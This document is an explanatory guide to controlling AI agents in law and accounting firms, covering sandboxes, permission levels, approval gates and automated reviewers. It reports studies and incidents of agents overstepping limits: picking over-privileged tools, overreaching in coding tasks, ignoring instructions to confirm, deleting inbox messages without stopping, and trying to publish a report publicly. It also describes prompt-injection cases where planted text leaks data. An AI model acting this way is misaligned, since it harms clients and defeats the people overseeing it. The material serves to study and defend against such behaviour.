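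Lander & Rogers suggest separating "draft email" from "send email" in the tool itself. If the firm disables sending, the agent can still prepare the message and leave it for the associate. This is safer than instructing the agent not to send, since it could ignore or misread the instruction.

### Agents that use a screen or browser

These rules assume that a tool call shows what the agent is about to do. But an agent that operates a screen makes calls such as "click at this position", which might open a contract or send it to the seller, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write policies about clicks and keystrokes.

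ceLLMate limits a browser agent by applying rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites. However the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to open or share a document, and that request usually shows what is happening more clearly than the clicks do. The rules require information from the website's developers about what each request does. Automatically working out the right rules from a user's task is still an open problem.

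Other designs put the check in the operating system. Zhou and Zhang describe CSAgent and ZTAC. CSAgent uses an operating-system service to judge an action by the user's intent and the current context. ZTAC identifies the exact object an action would affect and confirms, when the action runs, that it reaches the same object. This approach can cover desktop programs as well as websites, but it relies on a correct model of each application. If an update changes what a button does, the rule for that button may be wrong.

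For most firms, giving the agent a connector with clear tool calls is easier than letting it operate software through the screen. If a system works only through a browser, the agent should use a separate browser profile, signed in to an account that can access only the current matter.

### Four levels of authority

Writing a policy for every task would be too much work, so a firm needs general categories. Lander & Rogers set out four levels of permission. The table gives examples of where common tasks could fit.

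| Level | What the agent may do | Legal work | Accounting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Retrieve, summarise and draft | Find change-of-control clauses | Extract figures from invoices |
| 2. Propose | Recommend actions and prepare outputs, without carrying them out | Suggest changes to a supply contract | Suggest journal entries or a tax treatment |
| 3. Execute with approval | Act after a person explicitly signs off | Email the report to the client | Submit a tax return |
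| 4. Execute alone | Carry out low-risk, internal and reversible tasks | Sort copied contracts into folders | Tag invoices by supplier in a working file |

Lander & Rogers reserve level 4 for tasks with documented approval and continuous monitoring. Professional rules can require a stricter level than a task's apparent risk suggests. For example, the Alabama State Bar treats calendar entries as needing a documented checkpoint, so an Alabama firm should put them on level 3 even though they look low-risk and easy to undo.

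It's best to assign levels to actions instead of agents, because the agent reviewing the contracts reads at level 1, recommends at level 2 and sends at level 3. The levels also don't specify whose documents the agent may use, so the firm has to set the matter as well as the level. A level 1 agent with the partner's login can't email anything, but it can still put another client's confidential prices into a draft.

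### When nobody knows what access the task will need

The associate can't list every relevant document before the review begins. Contract 212 may refer to a framework agreement in another data-room folder, and the change-of-control clause may be there. Without access to that folder, the agent may record "none" for the contract, but granting access to the whole data room in advance gives it hundreds of documents unrelated to the task.

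Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly the permissions an agent needs can change. A user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project, so the agent needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, for which the agent only needs to read it. The agent could restart with new permissions, but it would lose what it had learned. If it continues without restarting, untrusted text that it has already read could influence which permissions it gets next.

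Zhou and Zhang distinguish information from authority. The reference in contract 212 is a good reason for the agent to ask for the framework agreement, but the seller's contract can't authorise the agent to open it. The firm can let the agent see the data room's index and request a document by name. The associate then decides whether the agent may open that document alone, and the report lists any request the associate refused.

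### Agents that choose more power than they need

Suppose the document system has one tool that opens a contract and another that exports the whole matter. The first tool times out, so the agent uses the second. The firm authorised both tools, and no rule prevents the agent from switching between them.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any one of them could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a case as excessive if, within five turns, the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

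Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The scenarios closest to a confidentiality breach were those where the powerful tool exposed more data than the task needed. In these, rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a test of harmful behaviour, but the model's rate of excessive tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training on tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

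The measure misses some unnecessary use, because it doesn't count an agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then turns to a powerful one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and counted both early use and any use of a powerful tool. Every ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on its second. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

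Parkinson and colleagues also tried labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. With Qwen3.5-397B, early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of tasks completed without one rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. The model mostly waited longer before using a powerful tool. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after a failure, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose to 51.1%.

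Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Without labels or extra instructions, it completed only 19.9% of tasks, but a firm might well prefer that the agent report a timeout to an associate rather than export a whole matter.

Even with labels and instructions, most models used powerful tools fairly often. The firm should therefore remove the export tool from this agent's list. It should also check add-ons, because they can bring excessive access. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or almost 10%, could do more than their tasks required.

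### How often agents exceed the task

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and colleagues, May 2026) covers only software work. Each of its 500 scenarios contained a harmless request and something nearby that the agent should leave alone. The researchers ran about 7,500 tests using four coding agents and six models, with the agents' permission gates turned off. They then used fixed rules to check the record of each run for forbidden actions.

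The agent program affected overreach more than the model did. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks.

The evidence that stating the boundaries helps is weaker than the rise from zero to 17.1% suggests. Qu and colleagues found that rise when they removed the passage on what the user had authorised in 76 hand-picked scenarios, with Claude Code running a model called GLM-4.6. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the full set, where other details of the scenarios also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the boundaries takes the associate one sentence, so it's still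 worth doing, but the permissions have to work without it.

The fixed rules may also overstate the problem. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every real case, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were acceptable. All of those false alarms came from one type of scenario.

*SNARE* (2026), which appears to share an author with Qu and colleagues' work, reports overreach in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks across 10,000 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke overreach, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. It's also unknown how far either result applies to legal or accounting work, because a law firm's files give an agent different reasons to overreach, such as a useful precedent in another client's files.

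### Access that outlasts the task

The agent may open its last contract on Tuesday and still have a valid token on Friday. In those three days, someone could steal the token or plant an instruction that makes the agent misuse it. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this leftover access as a separate problem from checking individual calls, because a system can check every call correctly and still leave access open after its last use.

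The firm can revoke the token when the partner accepts the report, with the expiry date as a fallback. Closing the matter should also revoke any grant that someone forgot to revoke earlier. Revoking access becomes harder once agents delegate work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which records who authorised whom and withdraws access when no valid chain of authorisation remains. If two deals share an agent that looks up clauses, the agent keeps its access to one deal when the other ends.

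Revoking the agent's access to the contracts may leave extracts it has saved still readable. An email may also be waiting in a queue when the client replaces its contact person, so the mail system should check the recipient again just before sending.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a research agent is allowed to read a restricted matter and save useful clauses to the firm's precedent bank. A drafting agent is allowed to read the precedent bank and send drafts to clients. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they could let one client's confidential terms reach another. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that firms should examine what their agents can do in combination.

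In Parisel's method, the firm draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write somewhere that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the links that could connect parts of the business distant or sensitive enough to meet a threshold it chooses. Then it looks for groups of linked agents whose combined permissions would break a rule. Parisel illustrates the theory with an example but doesn't test it on a real firm. Because a link means only that one agent could influence another, the method could flag many harmless arrangements.

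SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, checks for such combinations while the agents work. It labels each agent, tool and database, records the path that information takes and blocks paths that the firm has forbidden. A firm could forbid any path from a restricted matter to an outgoing email, including one that passes through the precedent bank. The approach is similar to the data labels in FIDES and CaMeL. In their tests, SEAgent stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The design assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them, so the tests provide little evidence about compromised connectors or agents that exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement.

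The power to approve access can also be part of a dangerous combination. Parisel notes that an agent may have this power even if it has no access to sensitive files itself. If it can approve the research agent's request to open the rival bidder's files, the drafting agent can get their contents without opening them. The firm should count the power to approve access as a form of access, and not give it to any agent that reads the seller's documents.

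## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Some actions that an agent's permissions allow, such as emailing a report to a client, should still require a person's approval each time. Most agent programs include approval gates, so adding one takes little effort. Deciding where to put them is harder, because each request leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next.

### Three ways to decide

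When each action needs approval, the program shows a person every step that could change something, and the person allows or refuses it. The person can consider facts that no rule covers, such as a phone call that morning in which the client named a new contact. But the agent has to wait for every answer, and a review of 400 contracts can involve hundreds of steps.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions, for example "never delete anything in the data room". It is consistent, but one decision has to fit every case in the class, and the software has to recognise which actions belong to that class. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had a language model sort tools by their names and descriptions and then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools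 they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones may cause fewer errors.

An automated reviewer is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether a proposed action may proceed. Unlike a fixed rule, it can take the user's request into account, and it doesn't get tired as a person would. But it makes mistakes, and nobody can be sure in advance which actions it will misjudge.

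### How Claude Code combines them

Claude Code uses all three. Its automated reviewer runs in auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026. At that time, Claude Code still asked before every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Current versions now start in auto mode on every plan when opened in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions.

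In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the standing rules. If one matches, it allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. It ignores any "allow" rule so broad that the agent could run whatever code it liked.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions such as its own settings.
3. A second model reviews almost everything else. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, involve systems it doesn't recognise, or seem to follow hostile text.
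4. If the second model blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second model doesn't review edits in the working folder, so the agent could overwrite a scanned lease there without anyone checking. This is another reason for a law firm to keep the contracts in a read-only folder.

When Claude Code sends an action to the second model for review, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages. Text planted in a contract therefore can't reach that model directly, but the model also can't detect that a price in a draft email came from a contract that only the buyer's lawyers may read.

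The second model does take account of limits that the user states in conversation, so if the partner types "don't send anything until I've read it", it should block the email. However, it looks for that sentence in the conversation each time, and the sentence can disappear when the program shortens a long session. A standing rule doesn't have this problem. A firm can also set a connected tool to "ask", and should do so for email. Where that setting applies, the second model can't approve the tool's calls on the user's behalf.

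OpenAI's Codex also combines fixed rules, approval settings, a sandbox and an automated reviewer. Office products are adopting a similar approach. Anthropic announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. A small firm on a Team plan could find that its agents have stopped asking for approval without anyone at the firm having decided that they should.

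The firm can avoid this by choosing the setting centrally. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that a centrally managed policy is the only layer of control users can't switch off.

### Why more requests can mean less protection

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention to each request as requests multiply. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and the figure was 97% in a later count. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

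An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue may explain that fall, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command early on. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a partner whose client could lose a deal.

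A sandbox can safely reduce the number of approval requests, because a person doesn't need to check a command that can't reach anything important. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, these requests fell by 84%.

Users also reduce approval requests in their own, less safe ways. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of the terminal version had a rule that let a programming language such as Python run without approval. A Python script can delete or upload files, so such a rule allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

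The number of harmful actions that a reviewer stops depends on what they see as well as how carefully they look:

harmful actions stopped = harmful actions × share shown to the reviewer × share the reviewer catches

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer sees only 50 of the actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and catches 90% of those 8, or about seven. Another sees all 1,000 but catches only half of the harmful ones, or five. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how well the firm chooses the 50 actions. If the 50 included only five harmful actions, the first reviewer would catch 4.5 on average, and showing everything would be slightly better.

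Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this trade-off with a simulation. The simulated reviewer judges every request correctly up to a certain number, called the capacity. After that, each request reduces the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × requests beyond capacity)

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automated guard scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sent every action. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the guard sent every action.

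The simulation shows that asking for approval less often can be safer if people tire in roughly this way. Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't show that they do. A firm also can't use it to work out how many requests a partner can handle in a day.

An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's model, 50 harmless actions gave such an attack a 40% chance of success when the guard asked for approval of 88% of routine actions. When the guard asked for approval of only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. In the data room, a planted instruction could make the agent request dozens of ordinary documents before the one the attacker wanted.

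The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected provide evidence from outside simulations, though some describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses rather than confirmed harm. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, one request showed only a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

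### When people set the rules in advance

Standing rules seem useful because people can make their decisions once, before they are tired. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and personal tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the user's requests and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

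One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average requests | Average time spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
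|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated reviewer | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did. They blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group allowed nearly all necessary actions.

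The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically and participants approved the other 133. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action and 46% in the group with the automated reviewer. Yan can't say why the rate was higher, partly because this group saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules sent them.

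"Ask" was often less cautious than it looked. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, as they had no way of knowing what would come up that day. A law firm knows more about its own work, so it can set "never" for other clients' files in advance.

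In the group with the automated reviewer, the reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but participants still approved almost half of them, so accurate detection alone doesn't prevent overreach. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a firm can't judge its approval gates by asking staff whether they feel in control.

The experiment took about 11 minutes, and nobody stood to lose real money or data. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules might have worked better. Yan later added participants to the standing-rules group to bring its size closer to the others, although the results were similar without them. Participants may have welcomed some of the overreach. At least 84% in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had asked for it.

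The experiment didn't have professionals supervise work in their own field, so it can't show how a lawyer would treat an email to a client. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved each action caught far more than the testers in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan described every action in plain language, and 7 in 18 of them were overreach, whereas the testers had to spot a single dangerous command among routine ones. A partner would have more expertise than either group but would see a bad request much less often than Yan's participants did.

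The best evidence on experienced users comes from software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a follow-up survey of 115. The practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, destructive actions, administrator rights or anything outside the task. How closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the work, the possible consequences and how much time they had. In a law firm, time is likely to be shortest just before a deal closes, when a misdirected email could do the most harm.

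Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan suggests that software could learn from them, for example by proposing a rule to allow messages to a recipient the user has approved many times. The user would have to confirm the rule. The two ideas are compatible if someone confirms it when they are not rushing to finish the task, and after reading the earlier messages.

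### How often automated reviewers are wrong

In the test with the swapped command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A tired person would have added little as a backup, because Anthropic reports that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

| Test of auto mode | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Actions beyond what the user asked for | About 17% |
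| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before improvements | 12% |
| The same kinds of attack after improvements | 7% |

All four figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the last two don't show how often auto mode fails in normal use. AmPermBench, a stress test of auto mode published in 2026, used deliberately ambiguous requests, and Yan notes that the reviewer missed some actions that went beyond what was asked. This matters for a firm because office instructions are often ambiguous. For example, "Send it to the client" doesn't specify who should receive it or which version to send.

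Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. People who work on riskier systems may prefer manual approval.

The reviewer seems to add little protection against prompt injection for recent Claude models. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer. The reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the success rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

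A reviewer's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked every action would miss nothing. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the test with the testers. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. A law firm could reasonably require the same review for emails that disclose a client's confidential information.

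### What a good request shows

A request to approve an action often shows only that action, although the reason to refuse may be something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an accounting example. A user tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals, but planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

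Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for requests:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record rather than the agent's description.
- Combine the action and the earlier steps that matter into one statement of the consequence.
- Link that statement to the evidence, and show where evidence is missing.

In the accounting example, the request would show that the attachment contains material from the invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It wouldn't label this a violation. The user would compare the request with the restriction on the same screen and decide whether to approve.

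The researchers tested this design against three others with 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
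| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range was from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new design also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each design.

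People may do worse in practice, where unsafe requests are rare and approval becomes a habit. A consequence statement can also mislead if the software behind it is wrong, and the researchers haven't tested whether people would notice.

That software can block actions without asking anyone. It tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it could block actions, the share of attacks with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Completed ordinary tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. If software can establish that an email breaks a clear restriction, blocking it makes more sense than asking a busy partner.

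For the report on the 400 contracts, a useful request might contain the following:

| Part of the request | What the partner sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email with one attachment |
| Recipient | The person's name, address and employer, and whether they match the client contact in the firm's matter record |
| Instruction | The associate's request in the original words, and any restriction from the client or seller |
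| Earlier steps | The report draws on 370 contracts because 30 scans wouldn't open, and it quotes one contract that only the buyer's outside lawyers may read |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the disclosure once the email has left the firm |

The recipient's employer matters most if the associate has picked the seller's lawyer by mistake, because the name alone may look familiar. The partner also needs separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach, a distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend that software make. If the partner stops the email because of the restricted contract, the agent shouldn't then try to share the report through an online folder.

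Agents do look for such alternatives. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Tying an approval to one action

An approval protects the client only if the agent does exactly what the person approved. Suppose the partner approves an email with a report attached, and the agent then adds a section to the report. If the mail system checks only that someone approved "the report", it will send the new version, which no one has seen.

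Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a system that ties each approval to the exact bytes of a file. Adapted to the email, it would work like this:

1. The agent prepares the message and attachment but can't send them.
2. The approval software calculates a code from the full contents, including the recipient's address.
3. The partner sees those contents and approves them. The software stores the approval with the code.
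4. Just before sending, a separate program calculates the code again. If anything has changed, it refuses to send.
5. If the codes match, it marks the approval as used and sends the email once.

Jing added two of these protections after tests exposed the gaps. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. A later version checked the file but let the agent use an approval again, and it blocked only 77.8% of such attempts. Making each approval valid for one use raised the figure to 100%. The firm must now ask the partner again even to correct a typing error after approval, but that seems reasonable for a confidential report.

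The software around the agent has to enforce the approval requirement, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and together they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous ones. Yan mentions a similar failure outside the laboratory, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

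### Whether people can keep up

Soldani argues that a single practitioner can no longer supervise Claude Code by attention alone. It can delegate work to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. At 33 seconds per decision, the typical time with Hossain and colleagues' design, a person would need more than nine hours to judge 1,000 requests. Nobody would wait that long for a search of 400 contracts, so a firm that required approval of every step would end up either rushing the approvals or not using the agent.

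Some users watch the agent work instead of approving each action, and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent this way takes expertise and constant attention. It gets harder as agents run more complicated commands, and harder still when one person watches several agents at once.

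These are good reasons not to ask about every step, but a firm can still ask about a few. Zhong and colleagues would let an agent change files freely where the filesystem can undo the changes, and involve the user only for sensitive access and a final review. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the clear cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. On this view, a firm should reserve approval for a few consequential actions that are hard to reverse.

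An action can look minor when it isn't, such as opening another client's file or taking the last of several permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result. The firm therefore has to strictly limit what the agent can read, and each approval request has to include the relevant history. Sending partners fewer requests reduces the risk that they stop reading them, but even a partner who sees one a day may stop if the last hundred were fine.

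There is also no agreed list of risky actions. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real colleagues may differ just as much, so the firm should decide which actions need approval before the work starts instead of leaving it to whoever is using the agent.

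### The gates for the 400 contracts

| Action | Decision | Who decides during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Search the contract copies, run text recognition and write drafts | Allow | Nobody |
| Begin the review according to a written plan | Ask once | The associate |
| Open a data-room document outside the 400 | Ask, with related requests in one list | The associate |
| Email the finished report to the client contact | Ask, with an approval for that exact email | The partner |
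| Email anyone else, open another matter, or change or delete an original contract | Never | Nobody |

Having a person approve the agent's plan is worthwhile because people seem to engage with plans more than with single commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but quality checks are useful here too. An associate who reads that the agent will search for "change of control" can tell it to look for share transfers as well, before it misses a clause in 50 contracts.

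Related requests for documents should arrive together, with the reason for each. If 20 contracts refer to the same framework agreement, the associate should see only one request for it. The list should show documents from unrelated folders separately, so that an unusual one stands out.

The partner approves the email because the associate chose the recipient and would probably miss a mistake in that choice. Separating the two roles is an old principle of financial control, but it works only if the partner checks the address against the matter record. The partner should also have reviewed the report before approving the email.

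If the partner doesn't answer, the email should wait. If the program sends it after an hour without a reply, it is treating an "ask" action as an "allow" action. The firm should name a second lawyer who knows the deal and can approve the email when the partner can't be reached.

With these gates, the associate might answer five or ten requests and the partner might answer one. If the associate starts getting dozens, the firm should find out which actions keep triggering requests and decide whether to allow or forbid them for the rest of the review.

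## Reviewing the finished work

An agent can stay within its sandbox and permissions, get every required approval, and still produce an incorrect report, so someone who knows the subject has to check the work against its sources.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make mistakes in audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they tested and concluded. Each of 11 models attempted 45 workpapers for six invented companies, completing every workpaper eight times. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met about 96% of the scoring criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 69% of attempts. On 44% of the workpapers, it met every criterion in all eight attempts. The criteria covered only about ten points per workpaper, so an attempt that met them all could still contain other errors. Several of the researchers worked for an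 audit-software firm.

A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss some of the mistakes. Agents compared the amounts customers owed with a cash report the client had prepared, when they should have used a bank statement. The figures may agree, but an auditor knows that a client's own report is weaker evidence. Agents also failed to find a detail in the most obvious file and concluded that it wasn't available, although another file contained it. In the data room, an agent could make the same mistake by reading a supply contract and overlooking a later amendment that added a change-of-control clause.

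### Two failures of review

In December 2025, an Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over invented citations and quotations, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The lawyer, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT to write text for a brief. Other partners reviewed it, as she knew they would, but the lead lawyer told the court that he hadn't regarded checking the cited cases as part of his final review. He argued that only one of 58 citations was false. The other side then identified fourteen places where the cited cases didn't support the brief.

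The firm's policy required anyone who used AI to review its output meticulously. Several qualified people read the brief, but apparently none of them opened every case it cited. A firm can reduce this risk by listing the checks and assigning each one to a named person.

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published it in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of. The book didn't exist, and neither did some of the academic papers the report cited. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o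 and kept the original recommendations.

A sandbox wouldn't have prevented either failure. To catch the errors, reviewers had to open the sources or know the field well enough to doubt them. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all its content before use.

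Having another model check the work isn't enough. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. He kept filing false citations after the court challenged him, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

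AI review can still be useful before a person reviews the work. When Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to correct completed workpapers, the share that met every criterion rose from 29% to 62%. Some workpapers scored lower after review, though, so a person would have to check the corrections too.

### Checking the report on the 400 contracts

Suppose the agent reports that 90 contracts have a change-of-control clause, 280 don't, and 30 are scans it couldn't read. The partner marks 40 of the readable contracts as high-value because losing any of them would change the price. The agent found a clause in 20 of those. The table uses assumed times of 15 minutes for a lawyer to read a contract and three minutes to check a quoted passage.

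| Contracts | Number | What the reviewer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | 40 | Reads every contract in full, with its amendments | 10 |
| Others with a reported clause | 70 | Checks every finding against its source passage | 3.5 |
| Unreadable scans | 30 | Reads every scan | 7.5 |
| Others marked "none" | 260 | Reads a random sample of 50 in full | 12.5 |

To trace a finding, the reviewer opens the contract, not the agent's summary. They check that the quotation is exact and comes from the signed version, then read the surrounding text and any definitions the clause relies on. For example, a clause may apply only if "control" changes, and a definition 30 pages earlier may set control at 75% of the shares. The reviewer must also decide whether the consequence in the agent's table follows from the clause.

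Links to source documents make review quicker. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal-software company Filevine, advises lawyers not to use any claim that lacks one. This rule is sensible for findings, but it doesn't work for an entry of "none", which has no passage to link to.

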